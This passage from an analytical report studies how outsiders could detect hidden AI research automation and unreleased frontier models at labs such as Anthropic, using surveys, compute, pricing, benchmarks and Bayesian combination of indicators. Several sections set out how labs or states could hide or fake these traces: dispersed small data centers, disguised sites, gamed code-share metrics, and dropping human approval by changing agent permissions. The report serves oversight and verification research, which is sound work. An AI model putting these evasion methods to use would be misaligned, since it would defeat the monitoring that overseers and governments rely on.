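
Anthropic's surveys supply a doubling time. The gain rose from 0.25 to 3, or 12-fold, in seven months. That is 3.6 doublings, so one doubling took about two months. Mythos Preview had been unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gave 3.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, settled on 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought the growth was slower. He put current uplift at 2 and the Automated Coder level at 20:

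5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months

Counted from August 2026, that is May 2028. The table shows how the answer in months changes with the other two inputs.

| Uplift now | Doubling in 2 months | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 8 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 13 |

The dates range from January 2027 to May 2029. METR measured an uplift of 1.2 for its returning developers, and Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4.

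The forecasters expected employees to overestimate their uplift, but pointed out that a constant bias doesn't affect the doubling time. If staff always report twice the true gain, the true gain went from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still a 12-fold increase. This works only if the bias multiplies the gain, because an error that adds or subtracts a fixed amount can change the doubling time a lot when the gain is small. If the true uplift at the start was 1.5 instead of 1.25, the gain rose only 6-fold and the doubling time was 2.7 months. If it was 1.1, the gain rose 30-fold and the doubling time was 1.4 months.

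The group had relied on the time horizon before, but forecasters disagree about what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They can guess the necessary coding uplift with more confidence.

### The November update

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. METR estimated that improvement in Anthropic's AECI scores had accelerated by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the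 current acceleration.

The forecasters needed the part of the speed-up that AI had caused:

speed-up due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (total speed-up − 1)

With METR's figures, the speed-up is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

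Speeding up progress 1.7-fold also requires much more than 1.7 times as much research labor. By Greenblatt's rule, it requires 2.6 times as much. Cotra's estimate of around 10 times is higher because it includes effects that this rule leaves out.

The update concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher stage, which comes after the Automated Coder. A company reaches this stage when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. In November, all the forecasters, using several methods, expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

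| Method | Main input | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulation, filtered | METR's estimate of the speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | Speed-up and staff reports | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated | Anthropic's chart | Late 2027 |
| Growth in labor uplift | Staff reports | Mid-2028 |

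To get their earliest date, Lifland and colleagues ran their simulation with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. This method is sound if the simulation is basically right, but so few runs had predicted such a speed-up that the evidence may instead mean the simulation is wrong. They looked for errors in it without reaching firm conclusions. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the expected date moved later, because the runs that met both conditions accelerated less steeply.

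Most of the dates fall in 2027, but the methods aren't independent. All use information about Anthropic, and most use either METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic's staff. If nostalgebraist is right that a change in training method lifted Anthropic's scores, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times faster than others, which could explain part of a steeper trend without any automation of research.

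METR's result also depends on how it analyzed the scores. Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than competitors do. With a total speed-up of 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI would account for a speed-up of only 1.3, about what Greenblatt had expected.

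### What depends on the company's word

Some of the inputs to these estimates come from sources outside the lab, and others exist only because the lab chose to share them.

| Input | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements and staff profiles | Public websites | Hard to tell which team a person works on |
| Total R&D expense | Company accounts | Mixes staff, training and research agents |
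| Uplift of open-source developers | METR's experiments | Public tools, and missing tasks |
| Scores of public models | Outside tests | Don't show why progress sped up |
| Scores of internal models | Anthropic's data, which METR reviewed | Outsiders can't rerun the tests |
| AI's share of code, and code per person | Anthropic | Measures quantity instead of value |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic | Wording, sample size and exaggeration |
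| AI's 80% share of the acceleration | METR's judgment | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

METR's review makes the internal figures more credible, because METR could compare them with other data and question the people who produced them. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. A rival government would be most interested in the same information, since those details could show which parts of the research AI had sped up.

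A company may have reasons to overstate or understate its figures. Chan and colleagues warn that labs might understate automation for fear of government intervention, while a lab about to sell shares might want its progress to look fast. An analyst who trusted none of Anthropic's claims could still test its public models, and those results alone suggested that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before. AI could account for none, some or all of that acceleration, so it would have sped up progress by a factor of between 1 and 1.7.

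## How the indicators change once AI does most of the research

Most of the estimates so far rely on how much research a given number of researchers produced in the past, how strong a model a given number of chips produced, and how many months passed before the public got that model. These relationships come from years when people did nearly all the research. They weaken as AI takes over that work, usually in ways that make outsiders underestimate the lab's AI capability.

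### Headcount, chips and algorithms

Research effort used to grow roughly in line with the number of researchers. In a lab with research agents, it also depends on computing power. Chan and colleagues note that such a lab could run as many copies of an automated researcher as its chips can support, around the clock. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of this process, separates two effects of better AI: each chip supplies more research labor, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks.

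Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers and its agents do the work of another 10,000 (all figures invented). A year later, better software lets the same chips do the work of 30,000, and the lab has hired 100 more people. Headcount has risen 10%, but research effort has risen from 11,000 to 31,100, or 2.8-fold. Progress speeds up by less than that because people and agents working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The model allows for this with an exponent λ below 1:

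increase in the pace of research = (increase in effort)^λ

If λ is 0.5, the pace rises 1.7-fold. Someone who counts LinkedIn profiles sees only the 100 new hires.

The relationship between chips and capability weakens too, because better algorithms raise capability without any new buildings. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about 6-fold a year, though their data are consistent with anything from no change to 50-fold. With training compute held fixed, algorithmic progress would have raised capability by about 0.3 of their units a year, roughly half of the 0.55 that leading models were gaining. At that ratio, a lab that gains 15 ECI points a year gets about 8 from algorithms and 7 from larger training runs. If research agents made its algorithms improve three times as fast, the lab would gain 3 × 8 + 7 = 31 points a year on the same construction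 schedule, but an analyst who used the old relationship between chips and capability would still predict 15.

In principle, outsiders could detect automated research from the models it produces. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much the compute needed to reach a given test score falls each year, and they would expect automated research to cause large, sustained drops. But the calculation requires knowing the training compute of recent models, which the leading labs keep secret.

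### Old lags and old trends

If a lab's release lag stays the same while its progress speeds up, its internal models get further ahead of its public ones. With a four-month lag, the gap is 5 points when capability improves by 15 points a year and 15 points when it improves by 45.

The gap also grows before anyone outside can notice. Suppose a lab suddenly triples its pace from 15 to 45 points a year. For the next four months it still releases models built at the old pace, so its public scores keep rising at 15 points a year. By the time it releases the first model built at the faster pace, the gap has already widened from 5 points to its new size of 15.

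Trends fitted to earlier years have the same weakness. In a January update, METR (2026) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024, and by November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months. The time horizon grows 3.6-fold a year at the long-run rate and 10-fold at the recent one. Extrapolating the long-run trend from about one hour in March 2025 gives 9 hours for November 2026. By then, public models had reached up to 27 hours, but METR measured this on a newer, harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

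Announced results remain more reliable, because they set a lower bound on a lab's capability whether people or AI did the research behind the model. But this bound goes out of date sooner. Three months after the proof, a lab that gains 15 points a year has added about 4 points, and one that gains 45 has added about 11.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Computing power may stay informative even if headcount doesn't. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and more thinking may not replace those experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks: human labor for tasks that agents can't do, and computing power for experiments, for running the agents, and for training the improved model. Automation removes the shortage of human labor, but the other three all require chips.

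Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labor and computing power start out equally important, a standard formula is:

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

L is research labor and K is computing power, both relative to today's level. The table shows how much research output grows if AI multiplies labor while computing power stays the same.

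| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Greenblatt's rule of thumb corresponds to the row for σ = 1, with slightly different weights. When σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling as labor increases.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labor and computing power are strong substitutes. Their other model accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing power as AI models grow, and there σ is close to 0. Which result holds depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If ideas that work on a small model usually work on a large one, a lab can test thousands of them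 with little computing power, but if they often fail at full scale, the lab has to run large tests. Whitfill and Wu caution that their data are limited, especially on research computing and wages, so neither result is conclusive.

How much a government can learn from watching a rival's data centers depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor. If σ is close to 0, the growth of the lab's computing power limits how fast its research can go, so an accurate chip count gives an upper limit on research speed. If σ is 2, the lab could multiply its research output with no change in the satellite images.

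Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that automating AI research alone probably won't speed up AI progress. Chan and colleagues cite them among those who expect compute bottlenecks. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a large acceleration should require much more computing power and happen as AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Outsiders can observe both, so a secret acceleration inside a lab with an ordinary number of chips would be unlikely.

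Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explored the opposite possibility in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Better software makes AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run, and they then improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up depends on diminishing returns. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time of the one before:

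time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^((1 − r) / r)

If one doubling takes 6 months, the next takes 8 months when r is 0.7 and 5.3 months when r is 1.2. Ten doublings, starting with that first one, take 60 months when r is 1, 38 months when r is 1.2, and 20 months when r is 2. An outsider counting chips would see no change in any of these cases. Even someone who knew the lab's software efficiency exactly would have trouble distinguishing r = 1 from r = 1.2 at first, because the second doubling would differ by less than three weeks.

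METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of these views. According to Mowshowitz, one of its central conclusions is that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year. Progress could speed up at a lab adding chips that quickly even if σ were close to 0, so faster progress reveals little about what the lab could do with a fixed number of chips.

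Counting chips is therefore still useful, but more for setting an upper limit on how fast a lab could be moving than for estimating its actual speed. The limit has to include chips the lab currently uses for things other than research. A lab that uses half its chips for research and half to serve customers could double its computing power for research without buying any more.

### Moving chips from customers to research

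A lab can move chips from serving customers to running research agents without changing the data center's buildings. Power readings wouldn't show the switch either, because both uses are inference.

Suppose a lab has 1 million H100e, with 500,000 serving customers, 400,000 used for training and experiments, and 100,000 running internal agents. If the lab moves a fifth of the customers' chips to its internal agents, internal inference doubles to 200,000 H100e, and customers lose 20% of their capacity, which they might notice.

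The lab could raise prices until demand falls to match the smaller supply. If each 1% increase in price reduces use by about 1%, prices have to rise by 1 / 0.8, or 25%. It could instead keep prices the same and tighten usage limits. If it does neither, the service slows down. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time per request is:

time per request = constant / (capacity − demand)

If customers had been using 70% of the old capacity, the time rises from 1 / (1 − 0.7) = 3.3 units to 1 / (0.8 − 0.7) = 10, three times as long. Real systems process many requests together, so their delays would differ, but any system running near capacity slows sharply when it loses a fifth of that capacity.

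A change in discounts might be a more specific sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold delayed processing at half price, which lets them use chips that would otherwise sit idle. A lab whose own agents can use every spare hour has less reason to offer that discount. If a lab ended the discount but left its ordinary prices unchanged, internal demand would be a plausible explanation, as would a surge in full-price business.

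The side effects may not appear if the fleet is growing. The table shows the same lab a year later, after its fleet has doubled.

| Use | Before (H100e) | A year later (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Training and experiments | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Internal inference | 100,000 | 600,000 |

Customers have 20% more capacity than before, while internal inference has grown sixfold. More efficient software would have a similar effect. If the lab in the first example could answer the same requests with half the computing power, it could move 250,000 H100e to research without changing price or speed. Good service is therefore almost no evidence against heavy internal use, while worse service is weak evidence for it.

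Chan and colleagues recommend comparing internal inference with the computing power that serves customers, because a lab that is only growing will expand both. In the table, the ratio of internal to customer use rises from 0.2 to 1. They warn that market conditions and investors' demands can also change this ratio, for reasons unrelated to automation. Only the lab can calculate it accurately. An outsider could look for a lab whose computing power grows much faster than its sales, but larger training runs or lower prices would produce the same pattern.

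### The last human task

Some measures of automation can be accurate and still give little warning that research is about to speed up. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated most of its research but still depends on people for one activity, such as setting the overall direction. The measures show a lot of automation, but progress has hardly sped up. When the lab automates the remaining activity, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures barely change.

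Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AI does its share of the tasks 100 times as fast as people and the tasks have to follow one another:

speed-up = 1 / (human share + AI share / 100)

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 17 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

Going from no automation to 50% doubles the pace, and so does going from 99% to 100%. A staff survey could easily detect the first change, but the second is well within its margin of error.

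A fixed threshold has the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and revised by researchers, suggests that governments rethink their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. At 50%, the speed-up in the table is only 2. A government that waited for the threshold would be acting early if automation then slowed, but might have little time left if the remaining half were automated quickly.

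The size of the final jump depends on whether experiments are a bottleneck. Suppose 10% of the original time went to waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten. Raising the automated share of human work from 98% to 99% then increases the speed-up from 8.5 to 9.2, instead of from 50 to 100. If experiments are a bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier model, outsiders have less reason to worry about a sudden jump that their measures miss.

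There is some evidence against a strict human bottleneck at today's labs. According to the discussion of Kwa's note on Anthropic's code output, if researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the useful code they produce. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase, so either the other work also sped up, researchers can partly replace it with more code, or much of the extra code is of little use.

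Choosing a research direction may be the task that people keep longest, and tests may also measure it badly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is difficult to apply to this task because success is hard to define and slow to confirm, as Newsroom America explains. In METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models may not lack research judgment for long. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes outperformed human experts.

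A rule can also be the last bottleneck. If a lab's agents could plan and start large training runs but a person had to approve each one, the lab could remove the delay by changing the agents' permissions. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues want labs to keep lists of what AI systems may do without human review. Changing permissions requires no new chips, staff or models, so it would leave no trace outside the lab until its results appeared.

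### How soon a faster pace would show

If inputs become less informative, outsiders can still watch the results. Ho and colleagues tested how well this works by simulating a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. A typical simulation had 600 models released over ten years and 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They used these scores to estimate each model's capability, then fitted two straight lines to the best models, estimating the date where the lines met as part of the fit. They counted the result as an acceleration if the later line was steep enough relative to the earlier one.

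It usually found the doubling within two to three months. Random noise in the data affected detection time most. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did, so an acceleration at a single lab would take longer to find. An eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling.

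The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated a world with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the settings. Even if it never missed a real doubling, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38 = 2.6. That would raise a 20% belief in an acceleration to 40%, which justifies a closer look but not a change of policy.

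On real data, the method found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below the researchers' threshold of 2. This was several months before the rise of reasoning models, when AI was doing little AI research. An alarm therefore doesn't show whether research automation caused the speedup.

The simulation depends on a steady supply of public models. At 60 models a year, about 15 appear in the first three months, but a single lab releases only a handful in that time. The simulation also assumes that each model's score is available on the date the model reaches that capability. Unreleased models, which would show an acceleration first, contribute no scores.

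If a lab takes longer to release its models as its internal progress speeds up, its public scores may never show the speedup. Suppose its internal pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year while its public scores keep rising by 15. When the pace doubles, the release lag is four months and the best internal model scores 5 points higher than the best public one. A year later the lag is eight months and the gap is 20 points, but the public trend is still a straight line. This could happen without any intent to mislead, for example because safety tests take longer or the lab increasingly prefers to keep its best models for research.

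Anthropic's scores are close to a real example. The scores of its internal models rule out the explanation that the company made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old pace. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at its public models could argue for that explanation. Outsiders have the internal scores only because Anthropic let METR publish them.

### Models that outgrow the tests

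Measuring capability is becoming harder even for people with access to the models, as Kinniment and colleagues concluded about public models in November 2026. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, these models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, so comparing them with those people reveals less about how much the models are improving.

Measuring a time horizon also requires people to finish the same tasks, and fewer manage it as the tasks get harder. ErnestScribbler explains that METR averaged the times of successful human attempts and ignored the failures. When nobody succeeded, METR estimated the time another way. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test for another possible bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend itself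 could be wrong.

Access to a lab's internal data doesn't solve this. METR's team at Anthropic could see benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and the company's forecasts for a future model, but was still very unsure how to combine the evidence. Sarma and colleagues expect outside observers' inferences from indirect signals to be "far less reliable" than monitoring by the labs themselves.

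Human comparisons will also take longer to collect. A 27-hour task takes one person more than three working days. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the equivalent task in November 2027 will take a person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. By the time someone finishes it, the models' horizon will have grown by another third.

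## Combining the indicators and allowing for deception

An analyst usually has several weak traces of a hidden model and no decisive one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a lab has made a breakthrough it hasn't disclosed. Some indicator, such as a sudden fall in the capacity it offers customers, fires in 90% of cases with a breakthrough and 10% of cases without one. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the new odds are:

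(0.05 / 0.95) × 9 = 0.47, or a probability of 32%

When the indicator fires, the probability of a breakthrough is still well below 90% because breakthroughs are rare. In 1,000 cases like this one, the indicator would fire in 45 of the 50 with a breakthrough and in 95 of the 950 without one.

A second indicator with the same error rates raises the probability to 81% if it is independent of the first. If both respond to the same cause and always fire together, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 32%. Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Let s be the share of cases in which the second indicator merely repeats the first:

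combined ratio = 9 × [s + 0.9 × (1 − s)] / [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)]

| Share of cases in which the second indicator repeats the first | Probability of a breakthrough after both fire |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 20% | 61% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 100% | 32% |

Even a small overlap between indicators makes simultaneous false alarms much more common. If two indicators each give a false alarm 10% of the time, both do so together 1% of the time when they are independent, but 2.8% of the time when they overlap by 20%.

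An indicator that doesn't fire is also evidence. If the second indicator is independent of the first and doesn't fire, its likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 cancels the first one's, and the probability returns to 5%. An analyst who collects only the traces that point to a breakthrough will therefore overestimate its probability.

### Estimates that share a source

In November 2026, an official could have collected four publications suggesting that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research: METR's assessment, Cotra's calculation, Mowshowitz's commentary and the AI Futures Project's new dates. The last three rely at least partly on the first, which Mowshowitz says moved many people toward shorter timelines. METR in turn got much of its evidence from Anthropic, so the four publications are much closer to one signal than to four.

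METR's figure of 1.97 for the acceleration has a similar weakness. As Brinsa explains, the figure comes from Anthropic's private report, so its agreement with the company's estimate doesn't test Anthropic's data.

One source sometimes supports several conclusions in the same document. Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees to judge what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic then based its risk judgment on that capability judgment. A reader who treated the two judgments as separate evidence would count the survey twice.

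Estimates of computing power often rely on the same Epoch AI figures for chip sales and ownership. Cottier and Bye used the sales figures to work out which chips were at Horinger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI treaties, used the ownership figures to estimate the maximum number of chips a secret data center could hold. An error in Epoch AI's sales data could affect both results.

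One way to find such dependencies is to suppose that one input is wrong and check which estimates would change. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated in a survey, several forecasts of automated research would change, but Epoch AI's count of cooling units would not. Estimates that change together should share one likelihood ratio. Deception can also make several indicators misleading together, since a company that wants to look weak can withhold papers, stop advertising jobs and make modest statements at once.

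### What each trace costs to hide or fake

The table ranks the traces roughly from the most expensive to falsify to the cheapest.

| Trace | Hiding it | Faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Large buildings | Needs a disguised, underground or underwater site | About $12 billion per gigawatt, even without computers |
| Chip deliveries | Needs silent suppliers or smuggling | Needs real purchases, or claims that suppliers' accounts may contradict |
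| Electricity | Needs private generation or a plausible other use | Power bills for a dummy load |
| Headcount | Contractors and private staff profiles | Job advertisements that lead to no hiring |
| Publications | Free, apart from lost prestige | Easy for vague claims, very hard for checkable proofs |
| Statements | Free | Free, apart from legal and reputational risk |

The $12 billion is the part of Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt that covers land, buildings and utility works, so an empty decoy would cost just under a third as much as a working data center. Faking the electricity use is far cheaper. If power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, a figure invented for this example, electric heaters could imitate 100 MW of computing for a year for:

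100 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 = $53 million

Publications are hard to rank because results are easy to withhold but can be very hard to fake. A lab can't fake a proof that anyone can check by computer, but it could exaggerate how much of the proof its AI found without help.

Smaller data centers are easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100e. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square meters, but its large cooling equipment makes it stand out, since only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. At about 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. The 10 MW limit is based on a single open-source classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect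 smaller sites.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret data centers of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they consider the upper end difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examined sites of 100,000 H100e and found that maintenance is the main obstacle on the seabed, because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. A mine would be easier to maintain. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, since equipment could arrive in normal shipments and staff come and go without attracting attention.

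Better chips will also make large clusters easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and that computing per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only 130 / 1.6³ ≈ 32 MW after three years.

A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e could be enough to train a leading model, since it could match Grok 4's training compute in under three months. Satellite images are therefore good evidence against a secret fleet the size of OpenAI's, but much weaker evidence against a single secret training run.

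Chip records also limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for, which is roughly the most such a cluster could contain.

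Secret buildings matter more for states than for commercial labs, because a lab can train a secret model in a publicly known data center by hiding only what the chips are doing.

### Hiding and exaggerating

Hiding and exaggeration weaken the evidence in different ways. The table uses the same indicator as before, which fires in 90% of cases with a breakthrough and 10% of cases without one, and again assumes a 5% initial chance of a breakthrough.

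| | Probability after a signal | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 32% | 0.6% |
| Half the labs with a breakthrough hide the signal | 19% | 3.1% |
| A fifth of the labs with no breakthrough and no signal fake one | 14% | 0.7% |

If a lab hides signs of a breakthrough, the probability that one has occurred when no alarm is raised is five times as high as it would be without hiding. Faking signs of a breakthrough barely changes what an analyst can infer from the absence of an alarm, but it cuts the value of an alarm by more than half. An analyst therefore needs to judge whether a particular lab has more reason to hide a breakthrough or to fake one.

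One reason a lab might understate its research automation is that reporting heavy automation could bring new regulation or require the lab to act on a threshold it set for itself. When Anthropic publicly reported a speedup of less than 2x, it gave its central estimate accurately but left out the private doubts that would have worried regulators most.

Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab disclosed a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors might speed up their own automated research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that companies could plausibly want to automate research in secret if doing so could produce extremely powerful systems within months. It also lists common objections, including that the energy use would be hard to hide and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. A lab might also need many customers to use its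 newest model, because training could depend on their interactions with it.

Companies overstate their progress in AI to attract investors, customers and recruits. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes inflated valuations and widespread "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating how much a product uses AI. Leading labs have exaggerated too. In December 2023, Google released a video in which Gemini appeared to respond to live video and speech, then acknowledged that it had used still images and written prompts. Musk also claimed prematurely that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt.

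States may exaggerate their capabilities to deter an enemy. At an air show near Moscow in 1955, Soviet bombers reportedly flew past the spectators, circled out of sight and flew past again, which led Western observers to overcount them. US intelligence then forecast far more of these bombers than the Soviet Union ever built, and the United States expanded its own bomber force. A government that exaggerates its AI capabilities could provoke a similar response.

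A lab can have both motives at once, so it helps to compare what it tells different audiences. Anthropic sounded further from its threshold in its August public statement than in its October investor filing. The two are compatible, but an analyst who read only the statement would get a different impression of the trend from one who read only the filing. A claim also deserves more weight when a false one would have served the company better.

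### Indicators that a lab knows about

Once a lab or a state knows which trace an observer relies on, it can change that trace without changing anything else. In 1995, US satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran in India, and American diplomats showed Indian officials the evidence. India called off the test, but its officials had learned what the satellites could detect. Before India's tests in May 1998, workers did much of the preparation at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning, and the CIA did not anticipate the tests.

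An AI developer could exploit a published detection limit. If satellites reliably find only sites above 10 MW, it could spread the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips over 100 sites of 1 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten note that new training methods need less communication between chips, which would make this more practical. A lab judged by the share of its code that AI writes could report a lower share by counting code as AI-written only if no employee had edited it.

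Observers can guard against deception by using traces that a lab would have to falsify in different ways. A lab can easily make its own statements consistent, but it would need help from the utility, the chip supplier and its staff to make power records, suppliers' accounts and employees' reports match them. A government could also keep some of its indicators secret, but outsiders couldn't then check and correct its method, as they can with Epoch AI's published model of cooling equipment.

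### How outside forecasters have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
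| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

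Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that their forecasts would have been fairly accurate if readers had taken "in six months" to mean six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, was also among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would make $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's yearly revenue was about $65 billion.

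Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged the S-shaped path of benchmark scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Not every group did badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, but AI reached 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

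These records give outside analysts some reason to revise their estimates of a lab's pace upward. But the forecasts concerned public results. If the gap between a lab's internal and public models had grown from one month to six, every forecast in Todd's table could have received the same score. The misses also aren't independent, because an unexpectedly fast trend made many of the forecasts wrong. Progress could next be slower than forecast.

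Company leaders' relative success at predicting AI progress may be a small clue about hidden models. A leader who has already used an unreleased model can better predict what the public will see. But optimism could also explain their success, since progress beat most expectations in that period.

Analysts could build a more relevant record by writing down their estimates of a lab's internal frontier and grading them when the lab releases the model or reveals its score. For Model 2, they could have done this in August 2026. Their record would still omit models that no outsider ever learns about.

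### What more access would buy

One reliable indicator can be worth more than several weak ones. If an auditor could cut an indicator's false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% by checking why it fired, its likelihood ratio would rise from 9 to 90. The checked indicator would then raise a 5% probability to 83%, slightly more than two independent unchecked indicators would.

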